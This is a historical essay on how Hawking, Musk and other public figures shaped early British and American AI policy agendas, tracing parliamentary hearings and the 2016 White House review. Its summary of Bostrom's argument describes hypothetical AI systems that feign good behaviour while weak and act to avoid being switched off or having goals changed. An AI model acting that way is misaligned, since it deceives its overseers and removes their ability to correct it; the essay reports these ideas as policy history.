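# How public figures outside AI research shaped early government agendas on AI, 2014–2020

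## Who the commentators were and how influence is traced

Between 2014 and 2020, as national governments wrote their first policies on artificial intelligence (AI), several famous people outside AI research told the public what the technology would bring. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that it might threaten humanity's existence. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, feared that it could undermine human reason, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee described a contest between the United States and China. Some of these statements later appeared in official documents. It is harder to establish how much they changed what governments did, because officials were also hearing from companies, researchers and foreign governments.

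### AI and AI policy in 2014–2016

The revival of AI in the 2010s began with image recognition. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a competition in sorting photographs into categories, with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2023) recounts in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* that by 2016 AI had entered ordinary life through voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, machine translation and social media. Ordinary people also noticed its failures. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné reported that image-sorting software had labelled eighty pictures of a Black friend "gorilla". Each of these systems did one kind of job, and none came close to the general intelligence that the gravest warnings were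 about.

In March 2016, a Go match in Seoul brought this progress to a much wider audience. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but Galanos explains that many people saw chess as a matter of formal logic and believed Go depended too much on context for a machine ever to beat a champion. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then on games against itself. In the second game, it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake.

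Governments had very little in place at this point. The Stanford AI Index's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) treats Canada's 2017 strategy as the world's first national AI strategy and finds that more than 30 other countries and regions had published one by December 2020. It lists five strategies for 2017 (Canada, China, Japan, Finland and the United Arab Emirates), eight for 2018, thirteen for 2019 and six for 2020.

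For that count, the Stanford AI Index includes documents that aim to support the development of AI and maximise its benefits for society, and excludes broader digital plans such as Brazil's E-Digital Strategy. The United States therefore enters the list only in 2019, with the American AI Initiative, although federal bodies had been working on AI before then. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analyses 63 strategic AI documents that the federal government published or collected from 2016 to 2020. The dates of the national strategies therefore show when governments had a policy ready, by which time debate over AI policy had already begun.

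Spending was low as well. US federal agencies spent about $300 million on unclassified AI contracts in fiscal year 2015 and $1.8 billion in 2020, and even the 2020 figure was only a quarter of one percent of federal contracting. Both figures come from a keyword search of contract records, and vendors may add fashionable keywords to their bids. Governments had probably given AI little thought in 2014.

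### Elite commentary and "expanding experts"

Elite commentary consists of public statements on AI by people whose authority comes from outside AI research, such as statesmen, physicists, entrepreneurs, philosophers and authors. Hawking is the clearest example. Newspapers reported his remarks on AI because of his reputation in cosmology.

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts" and traces their statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The later thesis defines the type more exactly as a leading scientist who uses the prestige of one field to become a spokesperson in another. Earlier sociologists of expertise had mostly studied the vertical relation between scientists and the lay public, and asked whether lay people could also count as experts. The expanding expert moves sideways, from one field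 to another, and audiences find this borrowed authority hard to discount because a famous physicist looks like a representative of science in general.

Galanos also borrows a distinction between enactors, who voice expectations about a technology, and selectors, who judge which expectations deserve money or political support. In the literature on innovation, enactors normally build the technology they praise. The commentators on AI mostly did not build it, and they depended entirely on selectors. A warning from Musk had no official force until a committee, a minister or a budget office took it up.

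AI researchers may have left so much room for outside commentators because they were cautious about making claims. Yann LeCun, who had developed an influential type of neural network in 1989, suggested in 2018 that serious scientists avoided futuristic predictions to keep their credibility. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had earlier described a "certainty trough", in which the people who produce technical knowledge are less sure of it than committed supporters slightly further from the work. If that pattern held for AI, the people best placed to advise governments were also the most likely to hedge, which is a disadvantage in newspaper interviews.

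Some commentators are hard to place inside or outside AI research. Stuart Russell is an AI researcher who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, but in 2014 he signed an article in *The Independent* with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. Eric Schmidt is a software engineer by training but addressed governments as a former chief executive of Google. Kai-Fu Lee wrote his doctoral thesis on speech recognition but addressed them as an executive turned venture capitalist.

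The sensible test is what kind of reputation a particular statement relies on. By that test, the *Independent* article is elite commentary and Russell's technical papers are not. Schmidt and Lee also count as commentators, although officials had better reason to trust them on the technology than to trust a cosmologist.

### How an issue reaches the agenda

Agenda-setting is the stage of policymaking at which governments decide which conditions count as problems and which solutions deserve attention. The most widely used account of it is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say his framework explains policymaking under ambiguity, where there is "more than one way of thinking about the same problem". AI in 2014 fits that description well.

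As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that flow more or less independently, rather than as a sequence in which an official spots a problem, civil servants list the options and a politician picks the best one. The problem stream concerns attention, because officials take only a few of the many possible problems seriously at any time. In the policy stream, researchers, legislative staff and interest groups develop solutions, often over years, and trim them until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups, which together determine whether anyone in power has a motive to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a brief "policy window", though most windows close before anyone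 uses them.

Solutions therefore often exist before the problem they end up solving. University scientists wanted research grants long before any government worried about AI, and AI gave them a new reason to ask. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and standing in attaching a favoured solution to a problem that officials already notice.

Most of the commentators had a more limited part. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises the political scientist Åsa Knaggård's idea of the "problem broker", who uses knowledge, values and emotions to persuade policymakers that something is a public problem but leaves the remedy to others. Brokers need credibility, access to policymakers, persistence and the willingness to use them. Hawking had ample credibility but was not a persistent lobbyist. A commentator who also pressed officials for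 years to adopt a detailed remedy would be acting as a policy entrepreneur, and would probably achieve more.

Focusing events, such as disasters, scandals or a machine's victory in a famous game, can suddenly draw attention to a problem, but they don't do so reliably. Kingdon thought that even a major event might fail to hold attention unless it reinforced a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect depends on the policy field and on whether organised groups are ready to exploit the event. AlphaGo's victory could therefore matter much more to some governments than to others.

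An issue can reach the agenda without becoming law, so later scholars have split Kingdon's window into an agenda window and a decision window. The framework is also loose enough that a historian can tell almost any story as a meeting of three streams. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, and judge that few of them stayed faithful to Kingdon's concepts. The model is a good guide to where influence might enter, but it cannot show that a given essay or speech had any.

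### Four ways to frame AI

Officials could understand AI in several ways, so much of the contest was over framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that defines the problem, who is responsible and what sort of remedy fits. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have treated over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal personal choice, and as part of a public health epidemic. The case for regulating tobacco changed completely, even though the product stayed much the same.

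Four framings of AI competed between 2014 and 2020:

- Competition framing takes the problem to be the risk of falling behind other countries economically or militarily, and it points towards spending on research, skills and defence.
- Existential-risk framing takes the problem to be the possible extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, usually at the hands of a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain), and it points towards safety research or limits on development.
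- End-of-reason framing, which Kissinger made his own in 2018, takes the problem to be the loss of human understanding when machines reach conclusions people cannot explain, and its remedies tend to be inquiries and commissions.
- Ethics framing takes the problem to be harm to rights, fairness, privacy and accountability, and it points towards guidelines, audits and regulation.

AlphaGo's win could support at least three of the framings. A defence planner could see it as a sign that a foreign company led in a strategic technology, and a reader of Hawking could see it as a step towards superintelligence. Anyone troubled by opaque machines could point to the move that looked like a mistake. The win was less useful for the ethics framing. Alciné's photographs were better examples for that, as were DeepMind's dealings with the Royal Free London hospital trust. According to Galanos, the company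 trained its models on the data of 1.6 million patients and later admitted that it had underestimated the rules on patient data.

### Grading the evidence

Suppose that a celebrated novelist writes in the spring that AI will hollow out the professions and calls for a national institute to study the matter, and that a ministry publishes an AI plan in the autumn. Five kinds of evidence could connect the two. From weakest to strongest, they are:

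1. The essay merely precedes the plan. This shows only that influence was possible, and between 2014 and 2020 almost every AI policy came after some famous person's remarks.
2. The plan shares the essay's wording. An unusual phrase is a real clue. A common one is worth little, because expectations about a technology circulate until nobody owns them, and both writers may have picked the phrase up from the same journalist or think tank.
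3. An official quotes the essay, in the plan itself or in a speech or hearing. Now it is certain that the text reached somebody in government, although its effect remains open.
4. An insider testifies that the essay made a difference. People who sat in the drafting meetings know things that no document records. They also forget, and they may prefer to credit a famous author over a lobbyist.
5. The government's definition of the problem, its budget or its institutions change in the direction the essay asked for. In the example, the ministry founds the institute.

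The last kind of evidence, a change in policy, needs support from the others. Governments found institutes for many reasons, and a ministry could create exactly the body the novelist wanted without anyone there having read the essay. A policy change is strong evidence only when it comes with an insider's account or a documentary trace, meaning a quotation, a citation or copied wording in an official record. Even then, the ministry might have acted without the essay.

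Quotations are the easiest trace of influence to find and the easiest to overrate. An official who has already finished a plan may quote Hawking to give it a stronger opening. This is consistent with Kingdon's account, in which solutions often wait for a problem that will justify them. Signé, discussing recent research on the US Congress, raises the possibility that policymakers attend selectively to public signals that match priorities they already hold. A quotation may then reflect a view the official held before encountering the commentator's remarks.

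These grounds do not justify dismissing every quotation. Kingdon argued that ideas were "far from being mere smokescreens or rationalizations" and belonged to the substance of decisions. A few checks help to distinguish influence from decoration. A quotation in the passage that argues for a recommendation is stronger evidence of influence than one in the preface. The dates also have to fit, because an official cannot have taken a proposal from an essay that appeared after the first draft. The most telling check is to compare what the commentator wanted with what the document recommends. Schiff found that broad ethical statements in American AI documents often failed to turn into specific policy solutions, and a document that opens with a warning about human extinction may go on to recommend training more programmers.

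## Hawking, Musk and the British Parliament, 2014–2019

Hawking and Musk gave the best-known warnings about AI in these years. Britain is a good place to look for their influence because Oxford and Cambridge both had institutes studying the danger the two men described, and MPs quoted both of them during a 2016 inquiry into AI.

### Five warnings in nine months

The first warning was an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, which Hawking signed with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in May 2014. The four used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They began by arguing that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than those in a human brain do. A machine that surpassed its human designers could then repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who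 described it in 1965. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also mentioned autonomous weapons and economic dislocation, two nearer problems that governments would find easier to handle.

Hawking and his co-authors asked for very little. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on these questions outside four non-profit institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. The biographical notes under the article did not mention that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were connected to CSER. The University of Cambridge (2014) did so when it publicised the article a few days later, describing the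 three as members of CSER's advisory board.

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same danger. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October he took a question from the audience at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he guessed AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and leaned towards some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. His most famous remark came in the same reply, when he compared AI developers to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon he summons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

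Hawking warned about AI again on 2 December, when a BBC interviewer asked about his new speech software, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. He proposed no remedy. The article also included a contrasting view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a fairly long time.

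The fifth statement was much milder, and many more people who built AI supported it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference in Puerto Rico in early January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates it to 11 January and counts more than 70 early signatories, including the three founders of DeepMind. Hinton, LeCun, Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed, and thousands of others joined later. The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence. It called for research in law and economics as well as computer science, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Four days after the letter, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for such research.

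The letter is only partly elite commentary, since much of its authority came from AI researchers. They signed on to Hawking's fear only after somebody had turned it into a list of research topics. The list also made it easier for a government to act, because a research council could fund work on reliable software without taking a view on whether AI might end the human race. Still, the commentators were acting as problem brokers, and nobody who drafted or signed these statements had presented a minister with a worked-out policy. Musk came closest when he suggested oversight, in one sentence of an answer to a stranger's question.

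### Bostrom's argument and the popular version

Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, provided the most careful reasoning behind the warnings. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended the two claims on which he based his book two years later.

He called the first the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill in finding means to an end. If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently clever machine to work out what is good and then do it. The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paperclips would both do better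 if nobody switched them off, altered their goals or limited their supply of energy and materials.

In the book Bostrom also argued that a system able to improve itself might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it before anyone could correct a mistake in its goals. Testing would give limited reassurance, because a system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while it was still weak, whatever its ultimate goals. He concluded that people have to work out how to control such a system before they build it, since they may not get a second chance. He did not claim to know when such a system would be built.

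Each step is open to dispute. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, but engineers may only ever build a small, harmless part of that range. The argument about speed matters even more, because if progress from human to superhuman ability took decades, people could find and fix faults in weaker systems along the way, as they have with aircraft. Students of technology policy began to treat these as serious research questions, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*.

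Bostrom argued that a highly competent machine could be dangerous if its goal were badly chosen, even if it never became conscious or came to hate its makers and attack them, as in the popular version. Hawking had not mentioned goals when he spoke to the BBC, and had described the danger as a matter of who evolves faster. The difference between Bostrom's argument and the popular version turned out to be important in Parliament. An expert can dismiss the popular version by saying that such machines are a long way off, but that does little to answer Bostrom, who was asking what people should do in the meantime.

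### The Commons hearings of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines government policy on science. It can call witnesses and publish recommendations, which ministers normally reply to but need not accept. According to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), its inquiry into AI began because the government was unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one.

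MPs launched the inquiry in March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and asked for written evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and the "social, legal and ethical issues". Evidence about human extinction could fit only under the last of these. The committee had therefore set its agenda before any witness spoke, and the concerns of Hawking and Musk were at most a small part of it.

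The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) of 24 May begins with the chair, the Conservative MP Nicola Blackwood, remarking on how far views of the future diverged. She quoted Musk on "summoning the demon", contrasted his view with that of people who thought general AI was decades away, and asked Nick Jennings where things stood. She left out Musk's call for oversight, the only part of his remark that a legislator could have acted on. Jennings, a computer scientist and former government adviser who was representing the Royal Society, said that narrow AI was already in every smartphone, but that general AI of the kind in the films was "an extremely long way away".

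By her third question, Blackwood was talking about "overcoming potential fears and misunderstandings" and asking how the government could best support the sector. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, told her to let people test things. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, worried about keeping pace with South Korea, which had invested about $100 million a year for a decade, and Japan, which had just put $350 million into assistive robots. In a few minutes, the discussion had gone from treating Musk's warning as possibly true to treating it as a symptom of public nervousness that might hold back a promising industry.

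The Labour MP Graham Stringer returned to the subject, apologising for asking "the 'Terminator' question". He asked whether the witnesses saw any danger of AI getting out of control, as the fictional weapons system Skynet does in the film. Buckingham replied that "the sci-fi route" distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime. When Stringer observed that they were not ruling it out, Nelson answered that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. Stringer's colleague Matt Warman then asked about unemployment, beginning "Setting aside the Skynet problem". Blackwood closed the session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

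Stringer had asked about a system that becomes self-aware and rejects human control, and the experts mainly talked about when that might happen. Nobody on that panel discussed whether a capable machine's goals might go wrong without the machine becoming self-aware.

The second panel's witnesses were Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. Blackwood asked Moyes whether the polarised position in Hawking's article, that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, helped the debate. Moyes preferred to talk about weapons already in development. Cotton-Barratt defended the article. He reported surveys in which the average AI expert gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. Those estimates are hard to reconcile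 with Jennings's assurance about everyone's lifetime. Cotton-Barratt argued that a change of that size deserves study even when it is decades away.

Cotton-Barratt advised legislators not to try to settle the long-term questions yet, but said the rules they made for current systems should survive "quite radical improvements in capabilities". When another MP, Chris Green, asked how to align a machine's values with human moral codes, Cotton-Barratt said that researchers were still drawing up their agendas. That short exchange was the closest the hearing came to discussing Bostrom's actual argument.

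At the second hearing, Blackwood again began with general-purpose machines and again made little progress on the subject. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) of 28 June, Michael Osborne, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, called them "a very distant prospect". Osborne had signed the open letter of January 2015, so evidently not everyone who signed it thought general AI was near. He was there because of his research on employment, which he and Deloitte had used to estimate that machines could take over about 35 per cent of British jobs within 10 to 20 years. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte added that technology had destroyed some 800,000 jobs in Britain over the previous 15 years and helped to create 3.5 million.

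Figures like these probably explain much of the committee's drift. The committee had estimates of the effect on jobs, could name the industries affected and had an obvious remedy in training, but on the risk of extinction it had a survey of guesses about the 2040s and a request for more research. This fits Kingdon's point that solutions must look feasible before officials will adopt them, since even an MP who believed Hawking would have had trouble finding something to recommend.

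### What the MPs recommended

Blackwood left the committee in July, and her former colleagues published the report on 12 October 2016. They quoted Hawking and his co-authors in the sixth paragraph. The wording shows that the committee's staff had used a version of the article from the *Huffington Post*, in which dismissing intelligent machines is potentially "our worst mistake ever" rather than the worst "in history", as in *The Independent*. The quotation is solid evidence that the article reached the committee, but it appears in an introductory passage on whether general AI is possible, and none of the recommendations in the chapters on work and ethics depends on it. The committee cited a lecture that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had given at CSER for the opposite point, that existing systems only perform "specialised tricks".

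The MPs put skills first. Witnesses disagreed over whether AI would reduce employment, but nearly all of them wanted better training, and the committee scolded the government for a Digital Strategy that was due in January and still had not appeared. The chapter on ethics and law then dealt with five main problems:

- Verification means checking that a system does what its designers intended. Several witnesses said that no established method works for software that goes on learning after its release.
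- Transparency had AlphaGo as its example, because nobody could say why the program had played its strange winning move. The MPs thought this harmless in a board game and serious in medicine.
- Bias meant failures like the one Alciné had reported, which came from a Google photo app.
- Privacy meant DeepMind's access to hospital records, which newspapers had uncovered during the inquiry.
- Accountability covered driverless cars and autonomous weapons, where it was unclear who would answer for a mistake.

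The committee gave long-term risk no heading of its own. It touched on the subject under "Safety and Control", in a discussion of verification that treated a worry about superintelligence as a problem in software engineering. The MPs mentioned the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", a way to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption. Two of the kill-switch researchers, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, had signed the 2015 letter.

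The existential-risk institutes had more success with the committee than the famous men who had promoted them. The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project sent it joint written evidence. The MPs cited the Global Priorities Project on AlphaGo's move and quoted Cotton-Barratt on the need for "meaningful transparency". They also took up his remark that Britain led the world in this kind of research, and named the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as proof of its "intellectual leadership". Hawking had presented AI as a neglected danger to the species, but the MPs saw research on that danger, in part, as a national strength to build on.

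The joint evidence may also have influenced the committee's main recommendation on ethics, which was to set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The evidence had called for a "Warnock-style" commission, modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment in the 1980s. But others had made similar proposals. Nesta, an innovation charity, had published the case for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened, and Jennings praised the Warnock model at the first hearing. The committee had also recently persuaded the government to set up a Council of Data Ethics, so a second body of the same type was a natural next step.

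The MPs wanted the commission to work out principles and advise on "any regulation required on limits to [AI's] progression". A reader of Bostrom could see an opening there for limiting AI's progress, but the MPs did not expand on the idea, and they judged it too soon for sector-wide regulation. The government never founded the commission in the form they wanted.

The warnings, then, probably opened the meeting but did little to set its agenda. The inquiry grew out of the government's failure to explain its policy. The call for evidence covered jobs, skills, funding and ethics from the start, and the report would almost certainly have covered them even if Hawking had never spoken. The warnings probably did help the institutes get a hearing, because MPs had already read in the newspapers about the position Cotton-Barratt was there to explain. They also made public fear a subject in its own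 right, and several witnesses wanted more public dialogue to calm it. Officials set about managing that fear, though the commentators had wanted them to share it. The same warnings also reached officials in Washington, where the White House held its own workshops on AI during 2016.

### The House of Lords and the "far more mundane" risks

The House of Lords followed with a larger inquiry in June 2017, when it appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018, a month after Hawking's death.

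In their summary, the peers wrote that they had discussed superintelligence and the prospect of a world without work, and had concluded that many current hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality". They called the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They illustrated these with an ordinary day in which a phone picks the best moment to wake its owner, a faked video appears to show an MP attacking her party leader, software helps to read a chest X-ray, and a pleasant voice at the bank turns out to belong to a machine. A footnote on fraudulent emails cites a report on the malicious use of AI by the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, among others, another case of officials using the existential-risk researchers as authorities on near-term harms.

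The committee thought that films and newspapers had helped give the public a picture of AI far removed from the real technology. It told ministers to earn public trust and explain the risks, but did not ask the government to correct the press or present AI as wholly benign. This was a sensible response to a badly informed public but a weaker answer to Bostrom, because the poor quality of the films has no bearing on whether a very capable system could be given the wrong goal.

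The peers recommended a growth fund for small AI companies, more visas for skilled workers, a review of the big technology firms' hold on data, and new ways of checking datasets for prejudice. They proposed five ethical principles and rejected AI-specific regulation for the time being. They also asked the government to convene a global summit on norms for AI. The official announcement, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), tied ethics to national advantage, saying Britain could become a leader in AI by putting ethics at its centre. The ethics and competition framings had merged into one argument that did not include existential risk.

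In The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a writer for the London think tank immediately objected to the passage on mundane risks, quoting it, asking sarcastically what sort of fantasist could fear superintelligent machines, and giving Hawking as the answer. In SCL's *AI*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, a member of the Lords committee sets the warnings of Musk and Hawking beside the optimism of Google's chief executive and calls all of this the "context" for the report. That description is fair, because Hawking was part of the background to the peers' work, although they disagreed with him.

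When the Lords debated the report in November, the Conservative peer Lord Suri began with the same diagnosis. He regretted that "we have become used to seeing artificial intelligence as the enemy" and mentioned *The Terminator* and the *Avengers* films (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). Within a few sentences he had moved from hostile machines to hostile states, turning first to Xi Jinping's pledge to overtake the United States in AI and then to Vladimir Putin.

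Boris Johnson did the same in his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly as prime minister, on 24 September 2019. He spoke about technology and asked whether AI would bring helpful robots for the elderly or "pink eyed terminators" from the future. Many listeners remembered the terminators and a line about limbless chickens, but his serious argument was about surveillance. He described devices that collect people's most private data, said governments could use them for control, and urged countries to design new technologies for freedom and openness from the outset. He ended by inviting them to a summit in London.

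A British prime minister had now raised AI at the General Assembly, so the issue was certainly on the agenda. But he described the problem as one of privacy and authoritarian power, and he proposed no work on controlling advanced AI. By 2019, speakers in British politics mostly used the existential warning as an opening joke.

### The framing returns

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

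The summit seems to have owed more to events of the previous year than to Hawking's warnings or the Lords' 2018 call for a global meeting. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and millions of people had since tried a system that could converse on almost any subject. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers were now hearing the warning from the people who built the technology, and could no longer reply that the experts disagreed with Hawking. Musk also attended, and Sunak interviewed him on stage, but by then Musk owned an AI company.

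Parliament remained divided. In early 2024, a Lords committee that had studied large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, declined to rule out catastrophe. But techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* summarises the committee as finding that worry about existential risk "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities", much as peers had said in 2018.

On 17 December 2025, Lord Alton, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, opened a hearing by reading out Hawking's words about slow biological evolution from the 2014 BBC interview (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The opening closely resembled Blackwood's, but the rest of the session was quite different because this time the members stayed on the subject.

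One of the two witnesses was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had signed the 2015 open letter. He cited prediction markets that put human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, a decade or more before the date in Cotton-Barratt's surveys, and said that the best course was never to build superintelligence. Lord Murray asked him, "How do you stop it being developed?", a question nobody had asked at the May 2016 hearing. The Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had received in the post, and read out the actor Stephen Fry's praise from the cover, so a celebrity from outside the field was still helping to publicise the warning. Asked to rate his concern from one to ten, Yampolskiy said eleven. The other witness, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, said four or five and wanted the committee to give equal attention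 to jobs and education. At the end, Yampolskiy recommended that Britain ban the development of uncontrolled superintelligence.

Six weeks later, on 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI. One speaker called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government minister who replied would not speculate about legislation. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had by then tested more than 30 models, according to Hansard. On 3 February, Lord Tarassenko asked whether the time had come for a commission or working group on progress towards superintelligence. He suggested that the AI Security Institute convene it jointly with the Alan Turing Institute, where MPs had wanted to put their standing commission in 2016 (Hansard, 2026).

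## The Obama White House and Congress, 2016–2017

Unlike the British MPs who quoted Hawking and Musk, American officials stated how much weight the warnings deserved. On 12 October 2016, the same day as the Commons committee's report, the White House published a review of AI that concluded that concern about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. President Barack Obama took a similar view in a magazine interview published the same day.

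### Obama's interview with Wired

Obama guest-edited the November issue of the technology magazine *Wired* and chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, to discuss AI with him, according to MIT News. Ito wanted to persuade Obama that AI had outgrown computer science and become "very much a societal thing".

Obama distinguished specialised AI, which does one kind of task, from the general AI of science fiction. In the science-fiction scenario, computers become smarter than people, decide we are useless, and drug us or put us in the Matrix. Crosbie, in *Obama Reassures USA*, quotes him as saying that, "based on talking to my top science advisers", general AI was still a reasonably long way off. Obama still thought the scenario was worth considering because it stretched the imagination and raised questions about choice and free will that also applied to specialised systems.

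Obama had apparently also heard the warning first-hand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints his remark that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligent machines. Little evidence of elite commentary reaching government is as direct as this, because a sitting president names the commentator. But Obama took the warning only as a reason to keep watch. He saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching, so that a later generation could deal with it.

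Obama jokingly advised keeping "somebody close to the power cord" if a general AI appeared, according to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*. The joke does not address Bostrom's point that a capable system would have reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. His example was an algorithm whose only job was to get into the nuclear codes and launch missiles. If it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". This is closer to Bostrom's argument than the Matrix is, since the danger comes from the algorithm's goal. But in Obama's version a hostile person has chosen the goal, which makes it a problem for cyber defence. In *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016) highlighted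 Obama's proposed remedy. Obama compared malicious software to a pandemic, which no wall can keep out, and thought that early detection and quick vaccines might be a useful model for AI threats as well.

Obama said more about jobs. He said most people wanted to know whether a machine would replace them at work and were not worrying about the singularity, the moment when machines far surpass human intelligence. He talked about redesigning the social compact, mentioned a universal basic income without endorsing it, and said that society underpays teachers even though their job would be very hard for a computer to do.

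### "Little impact on current policy"

The official review was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, had set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016 to coordinate agencies' work, advise on policy and monitor the technology. The subcommittee wrote the review. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a White House policy adviser, was its executive secretary. Obama's science adviser, the physicist John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the covering letter. Before writing, officials held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended, and collected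 161 written comments.

Felten and his colleagues gave superintelligence four paragraphs in a document of more than forty pages. They fairly described runaway self-improvement, which might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Without naming anyone, they noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears, a description that fits Musk but not Hawking. They concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" and "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

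Holdren and Smith gave several reasons. The private-sector experts they consulted agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and they themselves called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. AI researchers had been too optimistic before. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. An intelligence explosion was not certain either, since machines might keep improving gradually even after they overtook people.

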